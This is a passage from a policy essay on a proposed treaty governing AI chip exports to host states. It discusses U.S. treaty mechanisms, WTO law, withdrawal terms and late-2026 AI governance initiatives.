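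Huawei can still supply a few governments that matter to it. Malaysia is leaning toward its chips for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), which carries a September Bloomberg story. The government had not announced a supplier (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026). If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, or 1.6 percent of Huawei's annual output.

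*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a longer version of the Bloomberg story, calls Malaysia's possible use of Huawei chips potentially the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also bidding for a government data center in Egypt, which led American officials to work on a rival offer. Egypt may get better American terms as a result, whether or not Huawei could have filled a second order.

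Malaysia could not switch its whole industry in the same way. According to CSIS, nearly half of its projected 2027 capacity was designed for Nvidia's advanced chips. At 3.1 kilowatts per GB300, 1.75 gigawatts would hold chips equal to about 2.1 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's total expected output in 2026. Hosts' large commercial data centers will probably depend on American chip designs for the rest of the decade. Because of this dependence, hosts have a strong reason to sign a treaty, but the United States has little reason to offer one.

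### How the United States could bind itself

The American Constitution and later practice offer three routes:

| Route | Approval needed | What it could cover | How a later president could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | All the duties in the draft, though Congress would still have to legislate for inspections in the United States | By withdrawing, probably without asking the Senate |
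| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both chambers, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote test | All the duties, with the domestic law in the same bill | By withdrawing, but the law stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Promises about how BIS will use powers it already has | By withdrawing |

All three can bind the United States equally under international law, but they differ in their effect on domestic law. An executive agreement could commit BIS to deadlines, notice periods and written reasons for refusals. It could not force a company in Virginia to admit foreign inspectors, and could not override a chip-control law that Congress passed later.

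Getting a treaty through the Senate and into force is slow. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the Protocol entered into force in 2009. A chip on sale in 1998 would have been several generations out of date by 2009. A chip treaty would also need votes from both parties, and members of both want tighter export controls.

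Senate approval doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. President Trump withdrew the country from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though nobody has tested that law.

A host also could not count on American courts to enforce U.S. commitments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty promise isn't automatically enforceable as domestic law, and the export control statute exempts BIS from most judicial review. An agreement approved by Congress, with the license deadlines written into the statute, would protect hosts best. An executive agreement is more likely, because a president could conclude one within months.

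### World trade law

Export licensing that favors some countries is already hard to reconcile with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI generally forbids limits on exports other than taxes and duties. Article I requires a country to extend any trade advantage it gives one member to all other members, and Article XIII applies the same principle to quotas. Exempting chips from licensing when they go to Germany but not when they go to Malaysia conflicts with these rules unless an exception covers it. A separate agreement on services, which would govern remote access to chips, has a similar rule against discrimination.

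The security exception covers, among other things, trade that supplies a military establishment and measures "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations." Washington could reasonably argue that it covers limits on chips likely to reach the Chinese military. A limit on chips for Malaysian hospitals would be harder to justify under the exception, unless the risk of diversion to China counted.

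In practice, trade law restrains the United States very little. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American chip controls in December 2022, and no ruling appears to have followed. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, which has left the body unable to hear cases since December 2019. Even a host that won a case might therefore get nothing, because the United States could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

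A chip treaty would not resolve the trade-law problem for countries outside it, because its signatories cannot give up another state's trade rights. In 2003, WTO members waived the ordinary trade rules for conflict diamonds so that countries in the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, could restrict trade with countries outside it. Members normally grant waivers by consensus, so China could block one for chips. The suppliers would then have to rely on the WTO's security exception, and their case would be easier to defend if any country could join the treaty by meeting published conditions.

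### Objections and replies

Skeptics doubt that a great power will accept limits when it can already get what it wants by bargaining. The United States has sometimes accepted limits, as when it let Soviet inspectors visit its missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it did so because it wanted to inspect Soviet sites. No host state can offer anything comparable, so the skeptics' objection is strong as long as Washington has no serious rival. American officials might do better to negotiate early, while they can still set the terms, but governments rarely give up an advantage years before they have to.

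A treaty that excluded China could also harden the division of the world into two camps. In July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with a possible headquarters in Shanghai. Belfield replies that export controls shut China out anyway, while a treaty would at least give it a way back in. Washington has since allowed limited chip sales to China. The January 2026 policy in the Federal Register caps a chip's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. Huxiu reports that the permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 brought in less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

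Drafters could reduce the danger by applying the same duties to every large data center in a host state, whoever made its chips. Hosts would then not have to choose between the United States and China, and China could join later as a supplier. But Washington, which has so far pressed its partners to remove Huawei equipment, would have to accept it in member countries.

Hosts would lose some control over their territory by admitting inspectors and sharing ownership records. Some have already lost control without being consulted, since BIS imposed license requirements on five countries in November 2026, and a treaty would at least give them a vote. That argument applies to Malaysia but not to Poland, which has so far accepted no such loss. Some governments will also refuse on principle. CSIS compares the caps to telling a country "you are not allowed to try." Equal treaty terms would remove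 that insult only if the supplier states accepted inspections too.

Finally, technology changes faster than governments can negotiate treaties and bring them into force. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, but it took more than another year to enter into force. Drafters can put a treaty's numerical limits in an annex that is easy to amend. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, technical amendments take effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. A chip treaty could use the same method with a shorter deadline for objections. Faster amendments would not help if training methods changed so much that chip counts were no longer a good guide to who could build a dangerous model.

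### Leaving, and the chips left behind

Most treaties let a state leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which would be too short for a chip agreement because a host could place large orders and leave as soon as the chips arrived. A year's notice would be safer, with the host's orders during that year limited to its annual average over the previous two years.

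Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty has no further duty to perform it but still answers for what happened while it was a party. This default leaves it unclear whether a departing host must keep guarding chips it received as a member. The treaty should therefore make the duties for each chip last six years from delivery, whatever either government does later. The Energy Charter Treaty offers a precedent, since it protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

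A written duty won't get inspectors through a locked gate. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. A supplier could refuse to repair the chips, but that would hurt slowly. At the failure rate Meta reported for its H100s, and if every failure were permanent, a site would lose about 9 percent of its chips a year:

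220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent

After three years the host would still have about three-quarters of the chips. The threat of missing the next generation is stronger because, as Belfield points out, a host can't easily stockpile chips against it.

The supplier could also offer to buy the chips back. If the host in the example left after two years, it would have spent about $1.1 billion on American chips. A buyback price that fell evenly to zero over six years would return about $760 million of that. A host that wanted to misuse the chips would refuse, but one that left over a trade or money dispute might accept.

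A fair clause would keep the host's security duties in force only while the supplier continued to provide repairs and software updates. Without such a clause, Washington could withdraw and still hold hosts to their promises for six years.

### Political openings in late 2026

Judging by published accounts, none of the main AI initiatives of late 2026 sets duties for host states. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines. The alerts could one day cover stolen chips or an attack on a data center, but a chip agreement without the United States,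 the main supplier, would have little to offer hosts.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is the broadest opportunity for host states to negotiate as a group, because nearly all of them are UN members. But Taiwan is not a member, and a year is too short to settle inspections and supply guarantees. Host states could more realistically use the talks to ask for common rules on notice and reporting.

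The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, is a set of voluntary commitments companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Host governments are not parties, but several of these companies run or rent data centers abroad. If the audits covered those sites, hosts and suppliers could have a tested set of security checks before any government had to negotiate one.
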